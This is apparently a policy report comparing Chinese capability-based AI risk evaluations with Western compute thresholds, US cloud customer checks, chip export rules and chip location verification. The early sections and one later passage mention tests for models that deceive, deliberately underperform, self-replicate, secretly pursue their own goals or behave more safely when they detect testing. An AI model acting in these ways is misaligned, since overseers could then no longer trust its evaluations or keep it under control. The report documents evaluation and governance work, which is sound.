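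The tests covered seven risk areas. In cyber offence, models had to break into servers to find a hidden string of text, and to analyse a software flaw and then write a working attack. In biology, they had to find errors in laboratory protocols and answer questions about hazardous material, and the testers also recorded how often the models refused. Other tests measured whether a model could change people's opinions, lie under pressure, deliberately underperform, or copy itself to other machines without supervision.

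No model crossed a red line, and none crossed a yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Most were green for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models were yellow. Most were yellow for persuasion. The tests were inconclusive on biological and chemical risks. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were yellow, and it wanted more detailed threat modelling before going further. It also found that newer models had lower safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion between AI agents.

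The February 2026 update of Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covers five areas and uses more complex cyber scenarios. It also examines how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory and tools. An agent acquires these after training, so its training compute cannot reflect them.

The 2025 results are now old. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that several models had crossed a key threshold on Concordia's risk-monitoring platform and that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold.

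### CAICT's benchmark and commitments

CAICT tests a wider and more everyday set of problems. Its AI Safety Benchmark, which began in April 2024, brings together more than 30 organisations through the AI Industry Alliance. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (AI Safety Governance Research Report, 2026), the benchmark has more than a million test items and uses over 20 attack methods. It first covered compliance "red lines", data security and social ethics. "Red line" here refers largely to content that a model must not produce, which differs from Shanghai AI Lab's use of the term. A 2025 revision reorganised the benchmark around content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

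In July 2025 CAICT published safety ratings for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, CAICT has anonymised most of the results it has reported, so a customer would have learned little about which models were high risk. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register their models for testing in June and July, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results.

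The safety commitments are voluntary too. CAICT drafted them through the alliance in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by the time of the 2026 report. The commitments cover risk management, the security of models, data and infrastructure, transparency, and research on frontier safety. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying them out, including their red-team methods and emergency procedures. Outsiders can check companies against these disclosures, but the scheme has no penalty for breaking the commitments.

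In an interview summarised by ChinAI, Zhang Linghan, a contributor to the Beihang symposium, says that China's rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. They depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and prompt reports to the government.

The China AI Safety and Development Association does not fill this gap either. Singer and colleagues call its creation a pivotal moment for frontier AI governance in China, but they expect substantial domestic challenges and growing geopolitical tension. CAICT places the association in its chapter on international cooperation, where it records a side event the association held at the 2025 World AI Conference. The association gives Chinese researchers a way to discuss test methods with foreign safety institutes, but it does not decide which Chinese models may be released.

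### What CAICT leaves out

The same CAICT report surveys foreign regulation in some detail, including the EU's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act. The EU and California both use a compute threshold to decide which models their strictest rules cover, but the report never mentions these thresholds or discusses controls on chips. Computing power comes up mainly as an expense, for instance as one reason platforms struggle to detect hidden watermarks.

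CAICT observes that models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters develop abilities that smaller ones never showed, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear. It takes this as a reason to assess models continuously as they change, whereas a Western advocate of compute thresholds would take it as a reason to look closely at every very large training run.

CAICT takes its examples of good practice from both Chinese and Western companies. For thresholds based on dangerous capabilities, it cites the work of METR, an American evaluation group, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a highly capable model. CAICT's approach to these thresholds is close to that of the American laboratories.

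Elsewhere CAICT does sort AI projects by compute, but to plan what China needs to build. In a report on computing infrastructure, it advises that pre-training a large foundation model takes a cluster of about ten thousand advanced chips with exaflop-level performance, or at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. Centres with about a tenth of that performance are enough to train or fine-tune models of around ten billion parameters or fewer. A cluster running at exactly 10¹⁸ operations per second would reach the EU's threshold in about 116 days of uninterrupted work, so CAICT's dividing line is not far from the one in EU law. CAICT's January 2026 report on the AI industry describes computing infrastructure as entering a "gigawatt-level" stage of competition.

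### DeepSeek under the two triggers

The two approaches can treat the same model very differently, as with DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek could calculate the model's training compute in advance, and the figure was about a third of the EU threshold, so the model did not trigger the presumption of systemic risk before or after training.

A capability test can only be run once a model exists. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested an updated version of DeepSeek-V3, released on 24 March 2025, and DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on the same base and released on 28 May. When the laboratory finished its evaluation on 10 July, the first model had been available to download for three and a half months and the second for six weeks.

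Both models were in the green zone for cyber offence, as were all the others. But the laboratory put most of the 18 models in the yellow zone for persuasion and could not rule out biological and chemical risks for most of them. Its tests therefore raised concerns about models of this class that the EU threshold would have missed. The yellow zone calls for controlled deployment, but by the time of the tests DeepSeek had already published the weights and could no longer control how its models were deployed.

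The laboratory also ran tests of general ability, and these show how compute can rank models in the wrong order.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Multi-step tasks with tools (GAIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Over three times the EU threshold | 30.0% | 44.8% | 12.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | About a third of the threshold | 53.3% | 79.8% | 20.0% |
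| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | About a third, plus later reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 83.8% | 50.3% |

The EU threshold covers only the weakest of these three models. The two DeepSeek models share a base, so most of the difference between them comes from what DeepSeek did after the main training run. The test scores would have been a better guide than the threshold for a regulator deciding which of these models to examine first, although high marks in mathematics do not make a model dangerous.

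Compute has advantages that the table does not show. Heim points out that developers know how much compute they will use before training begins. That amount also does not depend on how the model behaves, whereas test results may be misleading if the model detects that it is being tested. CAICT itself cites research in which reasoning models behaved more safely under evaluation than in normal use. Tse and colleagues add that ordinary tests show only the minimum harm a model could do, because a determined attacker may draw more harmful behaviour from it than the testers did.

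Developers can fix part of the timing problem by testing before they publish. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Testing at that point is early enough to address misuse of an open model by outsiders, but too late if someone steals the weights during training or the model causes harm inside the company before the tests are done.

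### Technical judgement or convenience?

The clearest Chinese statement on compute thresholds is in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which defines frontier AI by its capabilities, "without fixed thresholds for parameters or training compute". Its stated reason is that the frontier moves as technology improves and models gain new tools and permissions. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge lead the programme behind the report. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT are among the report's many contributors.

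That is some evidence of how Chinese specialists think, but it is not CAICT policy, because the report explicitly does not represent the position of any institution. The report also defines only its own subject, which is a much smaller decision than choosing which companies a law should cover. It accepts that frontier systems are typically built on models trained with large amounts of computing power.

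The DeepSeek example shows that there are good technical reasons to prefer capability tests. Such tests also suit the Shanghai framework and CAICT's report because both mostly address developers, who can test their own models. A compute threshold is more useful to an outsider who needs to know which developers to watch. Comparing the Shanghai framework with the EU's AI Act therefore exaggerates the difference between China and the West. OpenAI's framework is a fairer comparison because it also relies on capabilities.

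Convenience may still be part of the reason. A developer that reports its training compute reveals something about how many chips it has, and a Chinese company might not want Washington to know that while export controls are in force. None of these documents gives this as a reason, so it remains a guess.

A fair argument against this is that a compute threshold would have suited efficient Chinese developers very well in 2025, since DeepSeek's models were below it. Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT instead chose tests that could, and did, raise concerns about Chinese models. The harm to the companies was small, though, because the schemes were voluntary and CAICT withheld most of the names.

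CAICT's silence in one report is even weaker evidence, because the report is a guide to managing risk inside companies and does not recommend which developers a law should cover. Cheng Ying, the CAICT engineer who wrote in the Beihang symposium, cited the American reporting rule as a sensible example of narrow regulation, which is hard to reconcile with any institutional hostility to it.

Either institution could add a compute trigger without changing its approach. Tse and colleagues already want developers to repeat their tests after a material change to the training data, the architecture, the tools a model can use or how it is released. A large increase in training compute is not on that list but could easily be added, and the developer would know about it before testing could begin.

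## Customer checks for cloud computing and licences by cluster size

A cloud provider can notice a large training run while it is under way, before there is a model to test. If it has checked its customers, it also knows who is responsible, which is useful to both safety regulators and export-control officials. The American rules on cloud customers were first aimed at hackers but are now mostly about China.

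### The cloud proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule for companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing power on which customers run their own software. American providers, and foreign companies that resell their services, would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

Cloud providers would collect their customers' details under the supervision of the US Commerce Department. According to Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*, each provider would certify its checking procedures every year and send Commerce detailed information about its services and users. Commerce could assess whether the provider was complying.

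A provider would also have to tell Commerce if it learned that a foreign customer was training a large AI model that could be useful for cyberattacks. JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* says the report would have to include at least the customer's identity and information about the training run. Commerce did not specify how large the model had to be. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* says the commerce secretary would set the technical criteria later, and that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

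The secretary could also forbid providers to serve customers from particular countries, or attach conditions to the service. This would have let Commerce go from checking customers' identities to denying them access without a new law.

The official explanation for the rule, quoted in Friedman's *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers* (2024), was that foreign hackers had used American cloud services to steal data, spy and threaten critical infrastructure. But Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, named both non-state actors and China as concerns in an interview with Reuters, according to ITPro's *US proposes new 'know-your-customer' restrictions on cloud providers*. The rule covered only foreign customers, so an American planning a cyberattack could have rented the same chips without this check.

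The rule never took effect. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and two years later Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the Commerce Department as processing the responses. The requirement to report training runs was based on Biden's executive order, which has been revoked, while the identity checks were based on an older order from Trump's first term.

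### From cloud customers to chip licences

While the cloud proposal stalled, customer checks entered American policy through chip export licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has long had much more power over who receives a chip than over who rents one. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS did not consider cloud computing services to be exports. But BIS could make the buyer of the chips promise to vet the customers who rent them.

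An early version of this approach, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024), opened an existing scheme for trusted buyers to foreign data centres. Operators that accepted vetting and were approved could receive chips more quickly and reliably.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have extended this approach worldwide. It combined tiered licensing with exceptions for buyers that accepted security conditions, and created two classes of vetted data-centre operator. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, although most of it remained in the regulations until November 2026.

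An older rule, which stayed in force throughout, requires any company with a Chinese parent to have a licence to receive advanced chips, wherever the company is located. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance dated 31 May that the rule still applied. ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy the chips without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company.

The January 2026 policy on Nvidia's H200 chips extended customer checks to buyers in China. It allowed BIS to consider sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the exporter must confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely, and the Chinese buyer must vet its own customers for the same purpose. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s would have to screen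 its Chinese customers against American lists.

In the same month, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The act would let BIS regulate remote use of a chip directly. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, identifies two gaps that the act would close: rental from data centres in third countries, and rental from those in the United States, where BIS has little authority because selling a chip to an American company at home is not an export. The act had not become law by the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS, the think tank with a design for locating chips, supports the act but argues in its brief on it that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

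### The draft chip rule of March 2026

On 5 March 2026 Bloomberg reported that BIS was drafting a rule that would base licence requirements on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. The fullest Chinese analysis is *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), by Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. It came out on 24 March, after the government had withdrawn the draft rule.

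Yao and Li worked from press reports because BIS never published the text. They mix the reported terms with their own expectations of how BIS would have applied them, so the table separates the two. It gives cluster size in Nvidia GB300 chips or their equivalent.

| Size of purchase | Terms Yao and Li take from the leak | What they add |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 chips | A lighter tier for small purchases | Strict customer checks, and perhaps tracking of the chips throughout their use |
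| More than 1,000 | Approval from Washington before anyone could apply for an export licence | Disclosure of the site's purpose, tenants and model architecture; visits by American officials |
| More than 200,000 for one entity | Security assurances from the host government, and "matching investment" in American AI | Disclosure of core sensitive information |

The customer checks in the lowest tier are a reasonable inference because BIS guidance already describes them. A buyer would have to show that it was in business before October 2022, which helps exclude shell companies set up to evade the controls. It would also have to prove where its money came from and show whether its ultimate owner had links to China or another restricted country.

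The tracking is more speculative because it depends on Congress passing the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification, and on BIS then making tracking a condition of the exemption.

The sourcing is least clear for the middle tier. Yao and Li call prior approval likely, but they state the disclosure duties as fact without citing a report. They write only that the Commerce Department "may claim" the authority to send officials into foreign data centres. The conditions for the largest projects come directly from media reports.

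The draft had little support even in Washington. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls. Yao and Li also quote Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Khan agreed that the rule could help stop chips from reaching the wrong users, but called the licence requirements "overly broad" and worried that the administration would use them as leverage over allies. By 13 March a government website listed the draft as withdrawn.

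### A 5,000-chip data centre in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to build a data centre with 5,000 GB300 chips and rent most of them out.

Under the 2024 cloud proposal, a company outside the United States that resold an American provider's cloud service would have had to identify its non-US customers, including any in Malaysia. The proposal would not have covered the company if it bought its own chips and sold its own service.

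The March draft would have covered the project either way. Its 5,000 chips put it in the middle tier, between the limits of 1,000 and 200,000. According to Yao and Li, the company would first have had to ask Washington for approval, explaining what the data centre was for, how it would make money, who would rent the chips and perhaps what kind of models they would train. Only after that could anyone have applied for the export licence. Once the chips were installed, American officials might have inspected the servers and read the operating logs to look for military use or tenants from China. The company would not have had to arrange any investment in the United States.

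The rule now in force works differently. BIS released it in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's two separate licence requirements.

Advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, regardless of the size of the order. Qualifying buyers with an American parent company are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could.

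The second depends on the tenants and applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or another restricted country. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. Caixin's *美国限制GPU出口东南亚和巴西 中企海外租用算力之路阻断* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s. A GB300 is several times as powerful, so Chinese tenants could together rent only a few hundred of the 5,000 before the site exceeded the limit.

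The company could not easily avoid the limit by spreading Chinese tenants across sites, because data centres that share workloads over a network count as one. If it rented more than the limit to Chinese companies after the chips arrived, that change of use would need a licence. Data centres that were already over the limit when the rule came out must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

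Caixin describes the permitted amount as almost useless for models that need a cluster of ten thousand chips. That is true of the largest models but less so of smaller ones. At 16-bit precision, 12 million units equal 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, three-quarters of what CAICT recommends for pre-training a large foundation model. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their maximum speed, a training run like DeepSeek-V3's would take about four months, and one that reached the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take nearly 13 months. A Chinese company could still use a foreign data centre to adapt models or train modest ones, but it would fall behind in training the largest.

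### The Fudan argument against the draft

Yao and Li begin with the data-centre operator applying for chips, which would have to reveal its business to the American government and receive no comparable information in return. They call the review "one-way transparency" for this reason. The operator would probably have to name its customers to get the chips, and might lose their trust by doing so.

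Any licensing system causes some of this discomfort, and banks also ask customers intrusive questions. The stronger part of the complaint is that an export rule does not cover a data centre in Virginia, even if a tenant there trains the same model on the same chips. If the concern were what the model could do, the data centre's location would matter much less.

Yao and Li also argue that American inspections would interfere with the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security, and that the United States would increasingly treat data centres on that country's soil as an "enclave". Their example is Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with capacity from 200,000 GB300s, and whose European sites would all have come under American scrutiny.

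This argument relies heavily on inspection powers that Yao and Li only expected BIS to claim. But Chinese analysts aren't the only ones to raise the objection. Tan also expects customer checks on foreign data centres to give the United States more authority over infrastructure in other countries, and expects those countries to lose revenue and relationships. Tan thinks South-East Asian governments will object most.

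Yao and Li describe a division of power in which the United States would design the chips, write the rules and collect the profits, while other countries used computing power on American terms. They point to the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years. They think the draft would have extended this kind of bargain to other countries.

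This is their most convincing point. A customer check may keep a chip away from a weapons programme, but a payment into the American AI industry does not make the buyer's data centre safer. The condition also comes from the press reports, so the argument does not depend on their own guesses about enforcement. Khan's complaint about leverage over allies is nearly the same.

If Washington charges the rest of the world for access, Yao and Li expect AI development to split into a closed camp around the United States and another that has to develop independently. They concede that the policy could slow competitors and earn the United States a good deal of money in the short term.

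Whether a second camp can form depends on how many chips China can make. Tan agrees that burdensome checks could push foreign data centres towards Chinese suppliers, but notes that those suppliers have very few AI chips to export. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that if the United States enforced strict controls on chips and remote access, American compute would be 12 times the total available to Chinese firms in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be 17 if Chinese chip production grew slowly, or 5 if it grew quickly. In the slow case, other countries would have little to gain from joining a Chinese camp.

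Yao and Li were less successful in forecasting American policy. They thought the withdrawal of the draft marked a shift from broad restrictions to promoting American technology. They cited the American AI Exports Program, which Commerce had advanced on 16 March. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models and applications, so Washington could influence foreign data centres by choosing the suppliers. Eight months later, BIS issued a new restriction. Its limit on Chinese tenants applied worldwide, although the rule required no investment and imposed a new general licence requirement on only five countries.

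They did spot the weakness the November rule tries to fix. Even if a chip reports its location correctly, they wrote, a customer elsewhere can use it through the cloud. Their example was Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought chips through Malaysian subsidiaries and rented out the computing power to foreign customers. Commerce added Megaspeed to its export blacklist in November.

### The American security case

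Supporters of checks on cloud customers argue that if the United States has good reason to keep a chip out of China, it has the same reason to stop a Chinese company from using the chip over the internet. When BIS announced the November rule, it gave this as the rule's purpose. Supporters fear that China will use the computing power for weapons and intelligence, and Tan notes that cloud customers can rent the same kind of chips that the Pentagon uses for work on automated targeting.

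Tan cites a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips. Even if each chip counted only as an H200, INF Tech's rental would be three times the new limit and Tencent's twenty times. Both rentals were legal at the time.

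Some supporters of tighter controls also make a safety argument. Rhodium describes the view, held by Anthropic and others, that self-improving AI may be dangerous enough to justify slowing its development, but that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too. On that view, restricting China's access to compute makes it possible for the United States to slow down, so the same policy fits both the containment reading and the safety reading.

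Cloud controls also face American objections. Tan points out that a determined customer can hide behind shell companies and virtual private networks, or divide a training run between several providers. BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on physical chips, so cloud companies would have to do most of the checking. American intelligence agencies may also learn about Chinese AI development from Chinese use of American cloud services, and they would lose that source if the customers left. China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports, as it did in 2025.

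### Chinese reactions to the cloud controls

Chinese officials objected to the November rule within a day. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. The ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation. According to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", the usual Chinese term for applying American law abroad.

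Three searches in Chinese for official and expert reactions to the November rule and for scholars' views of the Remote Access Security Act found material from officials, journalists and brokers, but no academic texts. The rule was less than three weeks old in early December, so scholars may not have published on it yet.

The commentary that did appear is more practical than the official statements. In a research note of 24 November, Liu Xi of Sealand Securities, a Chinese brokerage, says the main legal change is that the test now depends on where the tenant or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, rather than where the machines are. Liu expects American scrutiny to reach Chinese companies that rent through an intermediary, and thinks splitting up clusters will not help much. The note also recommends the shares of Chinese computing companies, so Liu had a commercial reason to stress how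 much China will need domestic chips.

Zeng Lei, writing about data-centre investment in South-East Asia, says cloud providers will have to do more of the vetting. Banks that have lent to data centres with ByteDance or Tencent as customers may reassess the loans and ask for extra protection. An operator also risks a fine of $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, for each violation, and could lose all access to American technology. A cautious operator might therefore turn away Chinese customers who are well within the limit.

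Zeng also presents host countries as more than the victims described in the Fudan account. Singapore is seeking trusted access to chips, Indonesia has promised to implement the rule, and Malaysia is considering a law requiring data centres to disclose their operators and chip imports. That law would at least give the records to the Malaysian government, though they could still help the United States enforce its export controls if Malaysia shared them.

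The Huxiu commentary *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* ("China cannot build its AI industry into Nvidia's overseas customer", 2026) argues that Washington now wants to control who uses the chips as well as who buys them. But most of the piece is about China's own mistake in assuming that it could make up for a shortage of advanced chips by renting them abroad. It admits that Chinese chips are behind in ways that a comparison of individual chips does not show, such as how quickly thousands of them exchange data and how well a cluster recovers from faults.

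The harm will fall more heavily on smaller Chinese AI developers than on large companies. A *Southern Metropolis Daily* report, republished by Eastmoney as *美国收紧海外先进算力访问 如何影响中国AI公司？* (2026), cites analysts at the Japanese bank Nomura who expect Alibaba and ByteDance to gain ground on smaller rivals. The large companies have more money and existing chips, and Alibaba designs its own. Zhipu and MiniMax depend more on outside suppliers and may find it harder to train their next models.

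Chinese press coverage is not always hostile. Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026) describes the Remote Access Security Act as its American sponsors do, as an attempt to stop Chinese entities from getting around export controls.

### Checks against criminals, and checks inside China

Yao and Li never discuss customer checks as a defence against criminals or terrorists, and the measures they were criticising gave them little reason to. The November rule gives little reason to either, because its limit is based on how many chips Chinese companies rent and mostly not on what they use them for. A Chinese bank that rented 1,000 H200s to detect fraud would be over the limit, but a terrorist group that rented 50 to design a pathogen would not. The main exception for harmless uses covers commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products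 to shoppers.

The 2024 proposal was better suited to catching criminals because it would have identified foreign customers of any size. Chinese opinion on this version is the least known because the searches did not cover it.

Identifying users to prevent misuse has Chinese supporters. The Shanghai framework lists it among the safeguards for a model in the yellow zone, to guard against biological and cyber threats. That check applies to people who use a finished model, so it would not reveal a group training its own. A developer that wanted to cover this gap could ask cloud companies to make similar checks on customers who rent large numbers of chips.

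Since 2017, China's Cybersecurity Law has required companies that provide network access to verify their users' real identities, so Chinese regulators would find it difficult to object in principle to cloud companies verifying their customers. Under the H200 policy, however, a Chinese cloud company would carry out these checks to satisfy the US Commerce Department, which could block chip sales to it if dissatisfied with the results.

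## Verifying the location of exported chips

Customer checks depend on companies telling the truth about who they are and where their chips will go, and smugglers lie about both. Location verification would let officials compare the chips' stated destination with their measured location.

An exported chip is easy to lose track of because its American designer may sell it to a server manufacturer, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a reseller. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because researchers must extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered.

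### Timing a chip's reply

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares three ways of finding a chip from a distance.

| Method | How it works | Typical accuracy | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS and similar systems | The chip works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3 to 100 metres | Cheap to fake; unreliable indoors |
| Nearby networks | The chip reports which phone masts or wifi routers are in range | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure networks; usually needs an extra antenna |
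| Signal delay | Servers in known places time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | Imprecise; needs a network of secure servers |

IAPS favours the third method, although it is the least precise, because it is the hardest to fake. A single check has four steps:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key and sends back the signature. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because nobody knows the number in advance.
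3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

The conversion is simple:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If the chip's reply reaches the server within 10 milliseconds of the request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A cautious official would use a limit of 1,500 km, based on the speed of light in a vacuum (about 300,000 km per second), because radio signals travel through air at almost that speed. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, because cables take detours, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign its reply.

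A chip's owner can delay its reply to a server but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply proves very little, because the chip might be in China or might be close to the server on a bad connection. Replies to several servers narrow down where the chip could be.

In the example of the Malaysian data centre with 5,000 chips from the discussion of cloud rules, the server could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A reply from Hainan would take at least 19 milliseconds through fibre, and nearly 13 even at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules Hainan out. The chip could still be in Singapore, but that hardly matters if the only question is whether it has gone to China.

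Verifying a chip's location is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip in the city would have to respond to a server there within about one millisecond to show that it had not crossed the border.

IAPS thinks that software alone could show that chips are outside restricted countries, probably for less than $1 million over several years. Finding a chip that could be anywhere is harder, and IAPS lists several questions that engineers still have to answer.

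### What a location leaves out

A timed reply does not reveal what a chip is being used for or who is renting it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

Yao Xu and Li Chenyao of Fudan University saw remote use through the cloud as the gap in location checks. The November rule's limits on Chinese cloud tenants are meant to close that gap, but a location check cannot enforce them.

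IAPS suggests that regulators could use chip locations to find large groups of chips in the same area and roughly estimate the size of the model being trained there. A Chinese company that legally bought thousands of American chips might therefore reveal roughly where its main data centres are and how much computing power they hold, even if its work stayed private.

IAPS expects delay-based checks to deter most people from cheating, but not to defeat technologically advanced adversaries. A central register of chips would make large-scale cheating impractical for most groups other than states. Smugglers with a government's help could still cheat, and they are probably Washington's biggest worry.

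### CSET's assessment

The most careful recent study is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They assessed whether five kinds of check were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable: in-person inspections, video inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, inventory software, and remote geolocation. Only in-person inspections and delay-based geolocation met all four criteria.

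Feldgoise and colleagues then compared the costs of inspections and timed replies in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The researchers still recommend inspections for following up a suspicious result, because officials can learn from a timed reply where to look but not what is in the building.

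Overall, they are more cautious than IAPS. They expect location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also think the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. One is that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays CSET's figure. That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell apart two data centres in the same city.

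CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. That would address an American worry about chip companies policing themselves. It would do less to reassure a Chinese buyer, who would see an operator that answers to the US government.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties supported it in the House of Representatives. This first version would have required advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* gives examples such as export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software that authenticates the chip. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without permission.

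The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism that reliably shows whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The mechanism would have to do this only as far as is practicable, with techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. It could be software, firmware (the low-level software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals.

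Commerce could therefore carry out the committee's version without adding any function to a chip, by sending auditors to count chips at the buyer's site. However, Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips in or out before the auditors arrived.

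American chip companies opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful. Bill Foster, a physicist and co-sponsor of the bill in the House, said in November that Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America.

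In July 2026 Congress moved to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports the Chinese government's objection. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures, which removed the last obstacle in the congressional leadership. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three. As of 4 December, the final text was not public and Congress had not passed it. Faisal describes the chip-security part as a duty to use "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so the choice of method may remain open.

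The other two bills will affect how a Chinese reader interprets this one. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. In this package, location checks help enforce a ban. None of the three bills includes a test of whether a model is dangerous, so the containment reading is much stronger here than it was for reporting thresholds.

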